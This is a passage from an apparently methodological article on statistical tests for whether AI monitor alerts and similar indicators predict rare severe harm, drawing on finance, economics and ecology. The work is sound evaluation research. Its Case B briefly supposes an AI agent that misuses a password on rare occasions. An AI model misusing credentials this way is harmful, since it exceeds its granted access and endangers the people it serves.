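averaged over histories, with common histories counting for more. At the 0.9 quantile, outcomes overshoot the forecast 10% of the time. An indicator reading that raises this to 15% and one that lowers it to 5% both give a squared difference of 0.0025. A rejection could therefore mean that many alerts precede *safer* weeks, perhaps because engineers respond to them. The analyst has to estimate the direction separately.

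A test that doesn't assume a straight line still does poorly in Case B. If half of all weeks are flagged, a 0.99 quantile forecast that ignores the flag is about 14.1 in Case A, and losses exceed it in 2% of flagged weeks and almost never in other weeks. In Case B the forecast is about 12.4, and losses exceed it in 1.25% of flagged weeks and 0.75% of other weeks. Such a small difference is hard to detect when exceedances are rare. The test also counts only whether a loss exceeds the forecast, so it treats a loss of 20 the same as a loss of 12.5.

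The test also needs weeks with similar histories, and these become scarce as the analyst adds lags or control variables. Jeong and Härdle assume that the data are stationary and that the dependence between weeks fades quickly as they get further apart. If a developer changes its model every few months, the data may well not be stationary. *Quantile Granger causality in the presence of instability* (Mayer, Wied and Troster, 2025) proposes tests for unstable conditions, at one quantile or over a range of them.

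Victor Troster published an earlier, partly different test in 2018. It uses a parametric model (an equation with a fixed form) to forecast quantiles from past outcomes, then checks whether overshoots depend on the indicator's history. It can test a whole range of quantiles at once, which helps with the common problem of false positives from repeated testing. Someone who runs separate tests at 19 quantiles, each with a 5% error rate, should expect about one false positive from a worthless indicator.

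Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Does the price of strategic commodities respond to U.S. Partisan Conflict?*, applied Troster's test to monthly oil and gold prices from January 1981 to October 2017. Their indicator was an index of how often newspapers reported political disagreement. It predicted oil returns at low quantiles and gold returns at high ones, but not the median return of either. The test also gave an isolated rejection for gold at the 0.2 quantile, which could easily be due to chance. They estimated the signs of the effects separately, using quantile regressions on past values.

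Statistical significance alone gives little idea of how useful an indicator is. In *Measuring Granger Causality in Quantiles*, Song and Taamouti (2020) measure the strength of the relationship as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast's expected check loss without the indicator and its expected check loss with it. At the 0.99 quantile, knowing X reduces the check loss by about 17% in Case A and by only 0.3% in Case B.

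### Slowly changing indicators

Many plausible warning indicators change slowly. For instance, a backlog of unresolved alerts may stay high for months. With such indicators, standard tests can show predictive power that does not exist, especially when unexpected outcomes also affect the indicator.

This problem is familiar from attempts to predict stock returns with the ratio of dividends to prices. The ratio changes slowly, and an unexpected jump in prices immediately lowers it. Even a long record of such a series contains only a few big swings, and they can line up with returns by chance more often than the standard formulas allow for.

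Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose it restricts a product for months after a very bad week, and alerts fall because people use the product less. An unexpectedly large loss then coincides with a lasting fall in the indicator, which biases the estimated slope upwards and makes alerts look like a better warning than they are. If a bad week instead makes staff report near misses more diligently for months, the bias is downwards and can hide a real warning.

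Maynard and colleagues measured the distortion by simulating outcomes that their indicator could not predict, 10,000 times for each setting. A test with a nominal 5% error rate should have wrongly found predictability in 5% of these simulations. The results below are for the 0.9 quantile with 800 observations and a correlation of −0.95 between unexpected changes in the outcome and in the indicator. The middle column is for the standard quantile regression test, and the last is for the correction by Maynard and colleagues.

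| Share of a shock to the indicator that remains after one period | Standard test rejects | Corrected test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.8% | 8.0% |
| 99.4% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| 98.8% | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| 96.9% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| 75% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

More data did not solve the problem, as the highest rejection rate, 28.9%, occurred at the median with 1,600 observations. With a weaker correlation of −0.5, the standard test still rejected in 12% to 14% of simulations when shocks to the indicator never faded.

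The corrected test first estimates a range for the indicator's persistence. If the whole range is close to full persistence, the test removes the estimated bias from the slope and uses the most cautious result within the range. If the indicator is clearly less persistent, it uses an ordinary test with a slightly stricter cutoff. If the range covers both possibilities, it rejects the null hypothesis only if both tests do.

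In one set of power simulations, the indicator changed the spread of the outcome but not its median, as in Case A. With 800 observations and a moderate effect, the corrected test detected the relationship at the 0.9 quantile 88% of the time when 99.4% of a shock remained after one period, and 44% of the time when 96.9% remained. A rival test detected it 52% and 28% of the time, respectively. At the median, where there was no relationship, the corrected test falsely detected one in 4% to 5% of simulations. When the indicator instead shifted every quantile equally, the effect was easier to detect in the middle of the distribution. In one such setting, the corrected test detected it in 67% of simulations at the median and 48% at the 0.9 quantile.

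These results are encouraging for moderately high quantiles but limited for studying severe harm. The simulations stop at the 0.9 quantile, and collecting 800 weekly observations would take more than 15 years. When Maynard and colleagues gave the outcome very heavy tails, even the corrected test rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 11% of simulations with 800 observations. The corrected test also handles only one predictor, so an analyst cannot add exposure or last week's harm to the equation. The rival test allows several predictors.

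### Too few outcomes beyond the quantile

The standard tests also assume that estimated slopes are approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable when many outcomes lie beyond the chosen quantile. *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) showed that the conventional theory fails far enough into the tail, and developed a replacement from extreme value theory.

How far is too far depends on the number of observations beyond the quantile, divided by the number of coefficients:

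(1 − τ)T / d

where T is the number of periods and d counts the coefficients, including the constant. A rule of thumb from *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) is to use extremal methods when this figure is below 30. For indicators that vary continuously, simulations suggested that 15 to 20 is enough for the ordinary method. A rare flag is much more demanding, because only the flagged periods carry information about its effect. If a flag appears in 2% of periods, the analyst should divide the number of observations beyond the quantile by 50 instead of d.

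The rule implies the following minimum numbers of periods for ordinary inference. The first two rows are for the regression above, which has three coefficients.

| Case | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 30 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Continuous variables, threshold of 15 to 20 | 450 to 600 | 4,500 to 6,000 |
| Flag in 2% of periods, threshold of 15 to 20 | 7,500 to 10,000 | 75,000 to 100,000 |

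With weekly data, 9,000 periods span 173 years. The rule is approximate, and other researchers accept far fewer observations for some purposes. *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (2019) reports good results in samples of up to 1,000 observations from a method that extrapolates from a quantile with only three observations beyond it. By contrast, *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions and a Comparative Study* (2025) omits the 0.99 quantile for one simulated model with 1,000 observations because only ten would lie in the tail.

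Extremal methods replace the normal distribution with one that can be lopsided and need not be centred on the true slope. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016), an overview of the field, recommends estimating this distribution from many short stretches of the data. In each stretch, the analyst uses a less extreme quantile, so that about as many observations lie beyond it as in the full sample. For example, the worst 1% of 1,738 days is about 17 days, so in a 91-day stretch the analyst would use the worst 19%. The analyst then rescales the slopes from these stretches and uses their variation to build a confidence interval for the original slope. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data at random, does not work for such extreme quantiles.

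They tried this on 1,738 daily returns of Citigroup's shares from January 2009 to November 2015. The regression had seven coefficients, which leaves about 2.5 observations per coefficient at the 0.01 quantile. In the tails, particularly below the 0.05 quantile, the ordinary confidence intervals were often narrower than the extremal ones, so an analyst using them would have been overconfident. Under the extremal method, a fall in Citigroup's shares still predicted a drop in the lowest quantiles of the next day's return, but most of the other slopes were insignificant.

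One can also estimate a moderately extreme quantile and extrapolate to a more extreme one, assuming that the tail follows a power law. For Citigroup at the 0.005 quantile, where direct estimation was still possible, the two methods gave considerably different slopes. The slope for a previous fall in Citigroup's shares was −2.2 by direct estimation and −4.8 by extrapolation. For a previous fall in an index of financial shares, even the sign differed, with a slope of −1.0 by direct estimation and 1.1 by extrapolation.

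Extrapolation would be especially unreliable in Case B. Flagged weeks look almost like the others up to about the 0.99 quantile, so a curve fitted to those losses would not reveal the 20. Extremal methods also assume that extreme events rarely happen close together. That may be false for an AI system with a flaw that its developer takes several weeks to find and fix. Chernozhukov and colleagues say that researchers have to look at the data to decide whether the assumption is plausible.

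### AI news and crashes in technology stocks

*AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks* (Polat, Cepni and colleagues, 2026) uses causality in quantiles to test whether indicators of press attention predict the risk of a market loss. It contains no evidence about harm from deployed AI systems, but it illustrates how such a test works and which questions the test leaves unanswered.

Polat and colleagues studied crash risk in technology stocks tied to the AI boom, using price data at five-minute intervals. The study covers January 2015 to March 2026. Its three indicators are indexes of how often newspapers mention AI and related topics. One measures general attention, one concerns AI and the economy, and one captures explicit uncertainty about AI. Polat and colleagues used nonparametric causality-in-quantiles tests to test whether each index predicted future crash risk.

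All three indexes predicted crash risk, mainly when it was at "normal" or high levels (the middle and upper quantiles), so they do not seem to predict only the tail. Showing that they predict high crash risk better than normal crash risk would require comparing the strength of the effect across quantiles, because rejecting the null hypothesis of no predictability at each quantile separately does not establish a difference.

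The test does not show whether an indicator raises or lowers a quantile, so Polat and colleagues also estimated average derivatives, which measure how much a quantile changes on average when the indicator rises slightly. Increases in the general and economic indexes were associated with higher crash risk. For the uncertainty index, the effect at higher quantiles depended on the state of the market. If the effect of monitor alerts varied in the same way, an analyst could not tell operators that more alerts always mean more danger, even though the test had rejected its null hypothesis.

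They attribute the results to investors' attention and fear of missing out. That is plausible, but the test cannot distinguish it from other explanations, such as earnings announcements that generate AI headlines and unsettle share prices. Press coverage of AI has also grown greatly since 2015, which would violate the test's assumption of stationarity unless they removed the trend first.

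## Tests on volatility

Tests on volatility can detect an indicator like the one in Case A, which doubles the standard deviation of losses but leaves the mean unchanged. They use the size of every week's forecast error, so they often need less data to detect an effect than a test on a high quantile does.

### Predicting the variance but not the mean

Bodik and Pasche give formal definitions. X Granger-causes Y in mean if

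E(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and X) ≠ E(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y)

and in variance if

Var(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and X) ≠ Var(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y).

Suppose the flag is up in half of all weeks. In Case A, the variance is 2.5 for a forecaster who cannot see the flag, and either 1 or 4, depending on the flag, for one who can. The mean is 10 whether or not the flag is up, so the flag predicts the variance but not the mean.

An indicator that shifts only the mean can satisfy the definition of causality in variance, because a forecaster who ignores the indicator makes larger errors. Suppose a flag goes up one week in ten and raises the average loss from 10 to 12, while the standard deviation stays at 1. A forecaster who ignores the flag predicts the overall average, 10.2. The average squared error is then 4.24 in flagged weeks and 1.04 in the others, so the variance seems to quadruple even though the standard deviation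 does not change.

Hafner and Herwartz (2004) note in *Testing for Causality in Variance using Multivariate GARCH Models* that some earlier researchers subtracted a mean forecast based on all the available information, while others subtracted one based only on the outcome's own past. An analyst who wants to isolate the spread should include the indicator in the mean forecast.

### Regressing squared errors on the indicator

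The simplest test has three steps.

1. Forecast the average outcome from past outcomes, the indicator and exposure, and record each week's error e.
2. Square the errors and regress them on the previous week's indicator and squared error: e²ₜ₊₁ = a + bXₜ + ce²ₜ + noise.
3. Test whether b is zero.

Turbulent weeks often follow one another, so the test uses the previous squared error as the baseline that the indicator must improve on, just as a test on the mean uses last week's harm. A positive b means that a higher indicator goes with a wider spread.

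The test needs only the two dated series and exposure. It assumes that the forecast of the mean is adequate, that the relationship is roughly linear and stable, and that squared errors have a finite variance. The last assumption may fail for very heavy-tailed losses. *Adaptive estimation of vector autoregressive models with time-varying variance* (2010) shows that the standard test for causality in mean can be badly wrong when the error variance changes over time, so the analyst should use standard errors that allow for this in the first step.

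In Case A the true b is 3, because the variance rises from 1 to 4. The test needs about 30 flagged and 30 unflagged weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting this, according to the usual large-sample formula, compared with about 70 of each for the 0.9 quantile. The formula is rough for so few weeks because squared errors are very skewed.

In Case B the variance rises only from 1 to about 1.5. The same formula gives about 1,700 weeks of each kind, or 65 years of records. That is much less than the 300 years for the 0.99 quantile, but no company has records that long for an AI system. Even with that much data, the result would depend on the eight or nine flagged weeks with a loss of 20.

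A shorter record does not help much even if it includes a disaster. Suppose one loss of 20 follows a warning in a year with 52 flagged weeks. The average squared error in flagged weeks rises to about 2.9, but the loss also inflates the standard error. The estimate is then only about one standard error, so the analyst still could not reject chance as an explanation.

### Comparing surprises in two series

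Losses may have calm and turbulent spells of their own that last longer than a week. Economists often describe such spells with a *GARCH* model, which forecasts next week's variance h from this week's squared error and this week's variance:

hₜ₊₁ = ω + αe²ₜ + βhₜ

A large α makes volatility jump after a surprise, and a large β makes it fade slowly.

Cheung and Ng's *A causality-in-variance test and its application to financial market prices* (1996) uses models of this kind to remove each series's own volatility pattern before comparing the two. Javed and Mantalos's *Sensitivity of the causality in variance tests to GARCH(1, 1) processes* (2015) describes the procedure.

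1. Fit a model of the mean and variance to the outcome, and another to the indicator, each from its own past.
2. Divide every squared error by the variance that the model forecast for that week. A result of 3 means that the squared error was three times as large as expected.
3. Correlate the outcome's ratios with the indicator's ratios from one week earlier, two weeks earlier, and so on up to M weeks.
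4. Square the M correlations, add them up and multiply by the number of weeks.

If the indicator is irrelevant, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom in large samples. With M = 5, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 11.07. The analyst must choose M in advance. Hafner and Herwartz warn that the test can miss slow effects if M is small, while a large M weakens the test.

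This procedure suits two share prices better than a warning indicator, because it tests whether surprises in the indicator, rather than its level, precede surprises in the outcome. If a flag goes up at random in half of all weeks, it is always half a unit from its mean, so its squared errors never vary and the test cannot detect even the strong effect in Case A. The analyst can avoid this problem by correlating the outcome's ratios with the indicator itself. She also has to check the signs of the correlations, because the test squares the correlations.

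The test assumes that the standardised errors are independent over time, which requires a good model of each series. Cheung and Ng reported that it worked well in simulations and was robust to distributional assumptions. Javed and Mantalos simulated unrelated series of 300 and 1,000 observations and found it less reliable. With α = 0.19 and β = 0.8, a test with a nominal 10% error rate wrongly rejected the null hypothesis about 20% of the time at M = 1. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.94, the rate was close to 10%. They recommend simulating the critical values instead of taking them from the chi-squared distribution. They also cite earlier work in which ignoring breaks in the data severely distorted the results. The release of a new model could easily cause such a break in AI data.

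### Putting the indicator in the variance equation

An analyst can also add the indicator directly to the GARCH model of the outcome:

hₜ₊₁ = ω + αe²ₜ + βhₜ + γXₜ

The null hypothesis is γ = 0. The test uses the indicator's level and estimates the size, direction and duration of its effect. If α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, a one-week rise of one unit in the indicator adds γ to next week's variance and, on average, 0.95γ to the variance of the week after. A permanent rise of one unit eventually adds γ / (1 − α − β), or 20γ, to the weekly variance.

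The model requires observations at regular intervals, usually several hundred of them, and assumes that the equation has the right form and stays the same throughout. The forecast variance must remain positive. Analysts ensure this by using an indicator that is never negative and requiring γ to be at least zero, or by modelling the logarithm of the variance. If they restrict γ, zero lies at the edge of the permitted range, so the usual critical values do not apply.

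Rare jumps can distort the model's forecasts. With α = 0.05, a loss of 20 in Case B adds about 5 to the next week's forecast variance, which is normally 1 to 1.5. The model then predicts a period of high volatility that doesn't occur, because the jump was a one-off.

Hafner and Herwartz studied a related model that describes the variances of both series together. A test for causality in variance based on this model detected effects more often than the Cheung and Ng test, but the comparison favoured the joint model because they generated the data from models of the same family. The test's power also dropped substantially when they ignored asymmetries in volatility, such as bad news raising the variance more than good news does.

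### When a wider spread means a worse tail

If the distribution keeps its shape, a change in the standard deviation determines the change in every quantile. In Case A the distribution stays normal, so doubling the standard deviation moves the 0.99 quantile from 2.33 to 4.65 above the mean. An analyst who can rely on this can use data from ordinary weeks to learn about rare losses, which is the main attraction of volatility tests.

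The shape of the loss distribution may change in flagged weeks. Suppose that in 3% of flagged weeks the operator switches the system off and the loss is 0, and that the other flagged weeks are like unflagged ones. The variance is 3.9, almost the same as in Case A. But the chance of a loss above 13 falls slightly, from 0.00135 to 0.00131, whereas in Case A it rises to 0.067. A volatility test would reject its null hypothesis in both cases, although only the flag in Case A warns of harm.

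Case B shows the opposite error. An analyst who put its variance of 1.5 into a normal distribution would estimate the chance of a loss above 18 at about four in a hundred billion, but the true chance is one in 200.

One check divides each error by its forecast standard deviation and compares the extremes of flagged and unflagged weeks. In Case A the two sets look alike, so the flag has only a volatility effect. In Case B a loss of 20 is still about eight standard deviations above the mean. The change in variance does not explain this tail effect. The check works only if the record contains such a loss.

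### The dispute over growth-at-risk

Economists trying to predict recessions have argued over this distinction. *Growth-at-risk* is a low quantile of future economic growth, usually the 0.05 quantile, given current conditions. The dispute concerns a pattern that Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found in US data. When financial conditions were tighter, the bottom quantiles of growth were lower, but the top ones changed little. Their indicator, an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, combines 105 measures of financial activity. Current growth helped forecast the median but did little to improve forecasts of the tails. In the working-paper version, they report that forecasts using only earlier data gave similar results.

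A lower mean and a wider spread can together produce this pattern without any change in the distribution's shape. *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2020) gives an example in which growth always follows a normal distribution. When its mean falls from 0 to −2 and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, the 0.05 quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, but the 0.95 quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29.

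One way to separate a volatility effect from a tail effect is to compare tail forecasts from two models. In the first, the indicator can change only the mean and variance. In the second, a quantile regression, it can change each quantile separately. When Carriero and colleagues did this for US growth, models with changing volatility forecast the tail about as well as quantile regression did. The indicator may still warn of recessions, but their comparison gives little reason to think it helps predict the tail beyond its effects on the mean and variance.

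Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, raised the more basic objection that financial indexes move closely with the rest of the economy, so they may only repeat what employment and production already show. They therefore split the data into a "global factor", which captures movements common to economic and financial series, and a "financial factor", which captures what is left in the financial series. They then forecast US growth from 1984 to 2019, fitting each forecast only to earlier quarters.

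Adding the financial factor hardly improved the forecasts. None of the models predicted the 2008 recession, and their forecasts widened only after financial stress had surged late that year. When Plagborg-Møller and colleagues fitted a model to the whole period, the estimated probability of recession varied a lot, almost entirely because the mean changed. They also calculated expected growth in the worst 5% of cases, which hardly changed over time once they subtracted the mean. Data from 12 other countries gave similarly imprecise estimates of everything but the mean.

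The estimates are imprecise, so volatility and tail effects could still exist. The United States has had only two banking crises since 1980 by the count they use, so even a real effect would be hard to measure. But the result weakens the case for using financial conditions as an early warning, because an early warning has to work with the data that exist.

The question remains open, and economists still use the approach. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* interprets the tail results as switches between periods of high growth with low volatility and periods of low growth with high volatility. The Federal Reserve (2024) has modelled how financial conditions affect the whole distribution of growth, allowing that distribution to be lopsided. *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to select the predictors. In historical data, the lower quantiles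 fairly clearly move with financial conditions. There is much less evidence that these conditions predict a change in the distribution's shape, or that they add much information beyond current economic data.

Monitor alerts could likewise add nothing to a forecast of harm that already includes exposure, the difficulty of users' tasks and the date of the last model update.

### Rising variance before a tipping point

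Some researchers in ecology and climate science look for a gradual rise in the outcome's own variance, together with a rise in its *autocorrelation* (the correlation between its values in one period and the next), as signs that a system is close to collapse.

The idea is that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a share φ of any deviation from the normal level remains after one week, and new disturbances have variance s². Then

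deviationₜ₊₁ = φ × deviationₜ + disturbance

and in the long run the deviations have autocorrelation φ and variance s² / (1 − φ²). When φ is 0.5, the variance is 1.33s². At 0.9 it is 5.3s², and at 0.99 it is about 50s². Both statistics therefore rise as recovery slows, even if the disturbances stay the same size.

A team that reviews alerts from AI agents might behave like this. With spare capacity, it clears the backlog from a busy day by the next morning. As its workload approaches its limit, the backlog from each busy day lasts for weeks, and eventually the team may stop catching dangerous actions in time. But the method gives no warning of a sudden failure in a system that had not been weakening, such as the agent in Case B that misuses a password on rare occasions. And if variance rises but autocorrelation does not, the disturbances may simply have grown.

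Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) that researchers can easily overestimate how well these signs work because they often test them on historical collapses. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and then examined only those that had collapsed. The usual statistics gave false warnings more often than they should have. A system that collapses by chance must first drift far from its normal state, and that drift can raise the variance and autocorrelation.

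Studying more collapses does not remove the bias, because the researcher selects them all in the same way. An analyst who studied the months before well-known AI disasters would have the same problem. She should instead choose systems before knowing which will fail, and apply the same statistics to all of them.

### Alert surges and AI share prices

Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, used volatility to forecast surges in security alerts. They studied 251 million alerts that intrusion-detection software generated on an American university's network between December 2024 and February 2025. The alerts concern suspicious network traffic, not the behaviour of AI systems, but like an AI monitor's alerts, they are numerous, automatic and often false.

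For each minute, they calculated three features:

- *intensity*, a smoothed count of alerts;
- *momentum*, the latest change in intensity divided by its recent standard deviation;
- *volatility*, the standard deviation of momentum over five minutes.

Gurjar and Camp then used machine-learning models based on decision trees, one for each level of alert severity, to predict whether intensity would reach its 95th percentile within the next 30 minutes. They trained the models on the first 70% of the period and tested them on the rest.

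The abstract reports about 91% accuracy, with 89% of positive cases caught and 98% of warnings correct. The detailed results differ, with accuracy between 95.9% and 99.6% and a catch rate between 69% and 98.5%, depending on severity. High accuracy is easy to achieve when surges are rare. The figures for critical alerts imply that a surge followed only about 5% of the test minutes, so a model that never gave a warning would have been about 95% accurate while catching none of the positive cases. The actual model caught 93% of them, and 94% of its warnings were correct.

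Volatility's contribution is less clear. For critical alerts, removing it cut a combined score for correct warnings and caught surges from 0.89 to 0.45. But the paper attributes most of the predictive power to intensity in one place and to momentum and volatility in another. Much of the model's success could come from the tendency of high alert rates to stay high.

Gurjar and Camp had first tried a *Hawkes process*, a self-exciting model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. It fitted best on a 1% sample, but the estimated self-excitation shrank substantially in the full data. The self-excitation was strongest when they counted alerts in one- or two-minute intervals and weakened quickly with longer ones. The model did not generalize across severity levels or time scales, and it could not forecast surges well enough to be useful. Similarly, AI incidents may arrive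 in clusters without triggering one another, because a change in the background rate can also produce clusters.

The outcome in this study is the number of alerts. A surge in alerts can overwhelm the people who review them, but it may come from harmless scanning. The study does not test whether surges precede successful attacks. Predicting harm would require a separate record of breaches or losses.

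*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) uses daily share prices from March 2004 to March 2024 to measure volatility shared by 15 American companies involved in AI. The method uses a GARCH model to remove each share's own volatility pattern, then looks for days when many shares move more than expected at once. It then filters out shocks that also hit the rest of the stock market. The remaining peaks in shared volatility tended to fall around acquisitions, product launches and new regulations.

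The companies' shares rose by 1.6% on average on 22 April 2016, the day with the largest AI-specific shock. The measure records large price movements in either direction as they happen, and Campos-Martins did not test whether it forecasts later losses or harm from AI systems.

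## Tests on extreme events themselves

Whether a wider spread makes the tail worse depends on the shape of the distribution. An analyst can avoid making an assumption about that shape by looking only at severe outcomes and testing whether they are more frequent, or worse, after high values of the indicator, but this means ignoring most of the data.

### Counting severe weeks

In the simplest design, she chooses a threshold, marks each week as severe or not, and compares the share of weeks that are severe after high values of the indicator with the share after low values. The table shows the expected number of severe weeks per 1,000 in the two constructed cases.

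| Threshold | X = 0 | Case A, X = 1 | Case B, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.35 | 67 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 0.0003 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 16 | almost 0 | 1.35 | 5.0 |
| 18 | almost 0 | 0.03 | 5.0 |

The flag in Case A looks more alarming at a threshold of 13, and the one in Case B at 18. The ranking switches at about 15.2 and switches back above 20, because the rare loss in Case B is exactly 20. Someone comparing two monitors could therefore get either ranking by choosing the threshold. Evaluators should set the threshold before seeing the results, at a level of harm that matters to the operator or regulator, and also report results for neighbouring thresholds.

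If half of all weeks are flagged and flags are unrelated to severity, each severe week is equally likely to be flagged or unflagged, so the chance that five severe weeks are all flagged is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Observing five severe weeks takes an average of about 75 flagged weeks in Case A at a threshold of 13, 1,000 in Case B at 18, and about 158,000 in Case A at 18. In Case B, however, the higher threshold makes the difference between flagged and unflagged weeks clearer. About one in six severe weeks is unflagged at 13, compared with none at 18.

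A logistic regression can adjust for other influences:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bX + cS + d·log(exposure)

Here p is the chance that next week is severe, and S is 1 if this week was severe and 0 otherwise. A one-unit rise in X multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by eᵇ, which for rare events is nearly the same as multiplying the probability by eᵇ. At a threshold of 13, eᵇ is about 53 in Case A and 4.7 in Case B. At a threshold of 18, practically no severe weeks occur without the flag, so the best-fitting b is infinite. Software then typically reports a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, so a very good indicator looks statistically insignificant. Exact tests and penalised regression avoid this problem.

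If several severe events can happen in one week, a Poisson regression models their number:

log(expected severe events) = a + bX + log(exposure)

Suppose a chatbot service has 8 severe events in 40 weeks with many alerts and 3 in 60 weeks with few. Severe events are then four times as frequent per week in the high-alert weeks. But if users held 400 million conversations in the high-alert weeks and 150 million in the others, both groups have 2 severe events per 100 million conversations, and eᵇ is 1.

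The Poisson model assumes that events are independent and that their expected number is proportional to use, so it does not suit weekly totals compared with a fixed threshold. Analysts should divide these totals by the amount of use before applying the threshold.

### Granger causality in risk

These regressions predict one week ahead, but a warning may come earlier, or its effect may be spread thinly over many weeks. Hong and colleagues designed their test of *Granger causality in risk* to detect such effects. *The evolving liaisons between the transaction networks of Bitcoin and its price* (Bovet, Campajola and colleagues, 2019) explains the calculation.

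1. For each week, estimate a high quantile of the outcome from its own past, and do the same for the indicator.
2. Turn each series into 1s and 0s, with a 1 for every week in which it exceeds its quantile.
3. Correlate the outcome's 1s and 0s with the indicator's from one week earlier, two weeks earlier, and so on. Square the correlations, multiply each by a weight that depends on the lag, and add them up.
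4. Multiply the sum by the number of weeks, subtract the value expected if there is no link, and divide by the standard deviation expected in that case.

In symbols,

Q = [T × Σ K²(l/M) r²(l) − C] / √D

where r(l) is the correlation at a lag of l weeks, K sets the weights, M determines how quickly they shrink, and C and D are known constants. If the indicator is irrelevant, Q follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value above 1.645 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With a common choice of weights and M = 5, the squared correlation counts for 0.88 at one week, 0.25 at three weeks and nothing at five. As with Cheung and Ng's test, the analyst has to check the signs of the correlations.

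Bovet and colleagues used the test to check whether patterns in Bitcoin payments precede price crashes. In daily data for 2010 to 2013, crashes tended to follow days on which the number of outgoing payments varied more between users. The study illustrates how an indicator from a system's records can predict a financial loss, but its definition of a crash is mild because it includes any day below the 10% quantile, which should happen about three times a month. Hong warns in *Testing for Granger Causality in Extreme Risk* that at levels much closer to 0 or 1, errors in estimating the quantile distort the distribution of the test statistic, and proposes improved tests.

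The moving quantile is also a problem for research on harm because it rises after a run of bad weeks, and a very harmful week may then not count as extreme. A regulator would presumably want to count a death whether or not there were deaths last month. A fixed threshold solves this, but the weeks that exceed it tend to cluster.

### Spurious links when severe events cluster

Piero Mazzarisi and colleagues, in *Tail Granger causalities and where to find them*, simulated clustered extremes to see how they affect the Hong test. In each period, a series copied an earlier value with some probability and otherwise drew a new one, which was extreme 5% of the time. The copied value came from the series' own past or, if there was a causal link, sometimes from the other series. With a copying probability of 0.5 and no causal link, the Hong test wrongly found one in 13% to 23% of simulations, instead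 of the nominal 5%, and more data did not lower this rate.

The test was even worse at identifying which series came first. Mazzarisi and colleagues let series Y influence series X, but not the reverse, and used 10,000 observations to test whether X predicted Y. Raising the copying probability made extremes cluster more and strengthened the true link from Y to X.

| Probability of copying an earlier value | Hong test wrongly finds that X predicts Y | Likelihood-ratio test does |
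|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1% |

This could easily happen with AI incidents. Suppose engineers make a monitor more sensitive after every severe week, so alerts surge the week after. If severe weeks also cluster, another severe week often follows the surge. Alerts then seem to predict harm, but they don't improve a prediction that already uses the harm from two weeks earlier.

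Mazzarisi and colleagues propose the likelihood-ratio test in the last column as a remedy. It fits the copying model twice, once with the outcome copying only its own past and once with it also copying the indicator's. If the indicator is irrelevant, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution, and with one lag the 5% cutoff is 3.84. The comparison measures how much the indicator improves prediction beyond what past severe weeks already provide. The term cS in the logistic regression above has a similar effect, although longer clusters need more lags.

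This remedy assumes that a past extreme can only make another extreme more likely, so the test is not designed to find indicators that precede safer weeks. The test is also cautious, with a false positive rate of 1% to 3%, and detects fewer real links. When Mazzarisi and colleagues simulated changing volatility and defined extremes relative to a volatility forecast, the Hong test's false positive rate was only 5% to 8%. With 2,000 observations, it found an effect on the variance in 70% of simulations, compared with 44% for the likelihood-ratio test. The Hong test therefore seems reasonable when a good model of the moving quantile has removed the clusters, but a poor choice when the threshold is fixed.

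### The causal tail coefficient

Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2020), in *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models*, defined the *causal tail coefficient* as the expected rank of one variable when another is extremely large. It uses the outcome's rank, from 0 for the mildest to 1 for the most severe, instead of a threshold.

Suppose that harm equals alerts plus an independent shock, and that alerts and the shock are equally prone to extreme values. When alerts are extreme, harm is extreme too, so the coefficient from alerts to harm is 1. Half of all extreme harm comes from alerts, when alerts rank close to 1. The other half comes from the shock, and in those cases alerts have an average rank of 0.5. The coefficient from harm to alerts is the average of these two ranks, 0.75. Under the assumptions of Gnecco and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.5 in both directions means there is no link, and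 values between 0.5 and 1 in both directions mean the two variables share a common cause but neither causes the other.

For time series, *Causality in extremes of time series* (Bodik, Pawlas and Paluš, 2024) uses the highest rank that the outcome reaches over the next few periods, which gives the effect time to appear. A value must then be higher to count as high, because the highest of five independent ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.83 even if nothing predicts them.

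Bodik and Pasche therefore compare the coefficient with a baseline. For one period ahead, the two quantities are

Γ = limit, as v grows, of E[F(Yₜ₊₁) | Xₜ > v, past of Y and Z]

baseline = E[F(Yₜ₊₁) | past of Y and Z]

where F converts outcomes to ranks and Z stands for other relevant series, such as exposure. If Γ differs from the baseline, an extreme indicator changes the outlook for the outcome. If Γ equals 1, an extreme indicator is always followed by an extreme outcome, which is a much stronger claim. For example, extreme rain at the source of a Swiss river should always swell the river just downstream. It should only sometimes precede high water in a distant valley, when the same clouds move there.

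The estimation procedure has five steps.

1. Keep only the periods in which the outcome and the other series are not already extreme. By default, the outcome must be below its 0.8 quantile and a single other series below its 0.9 quantile.
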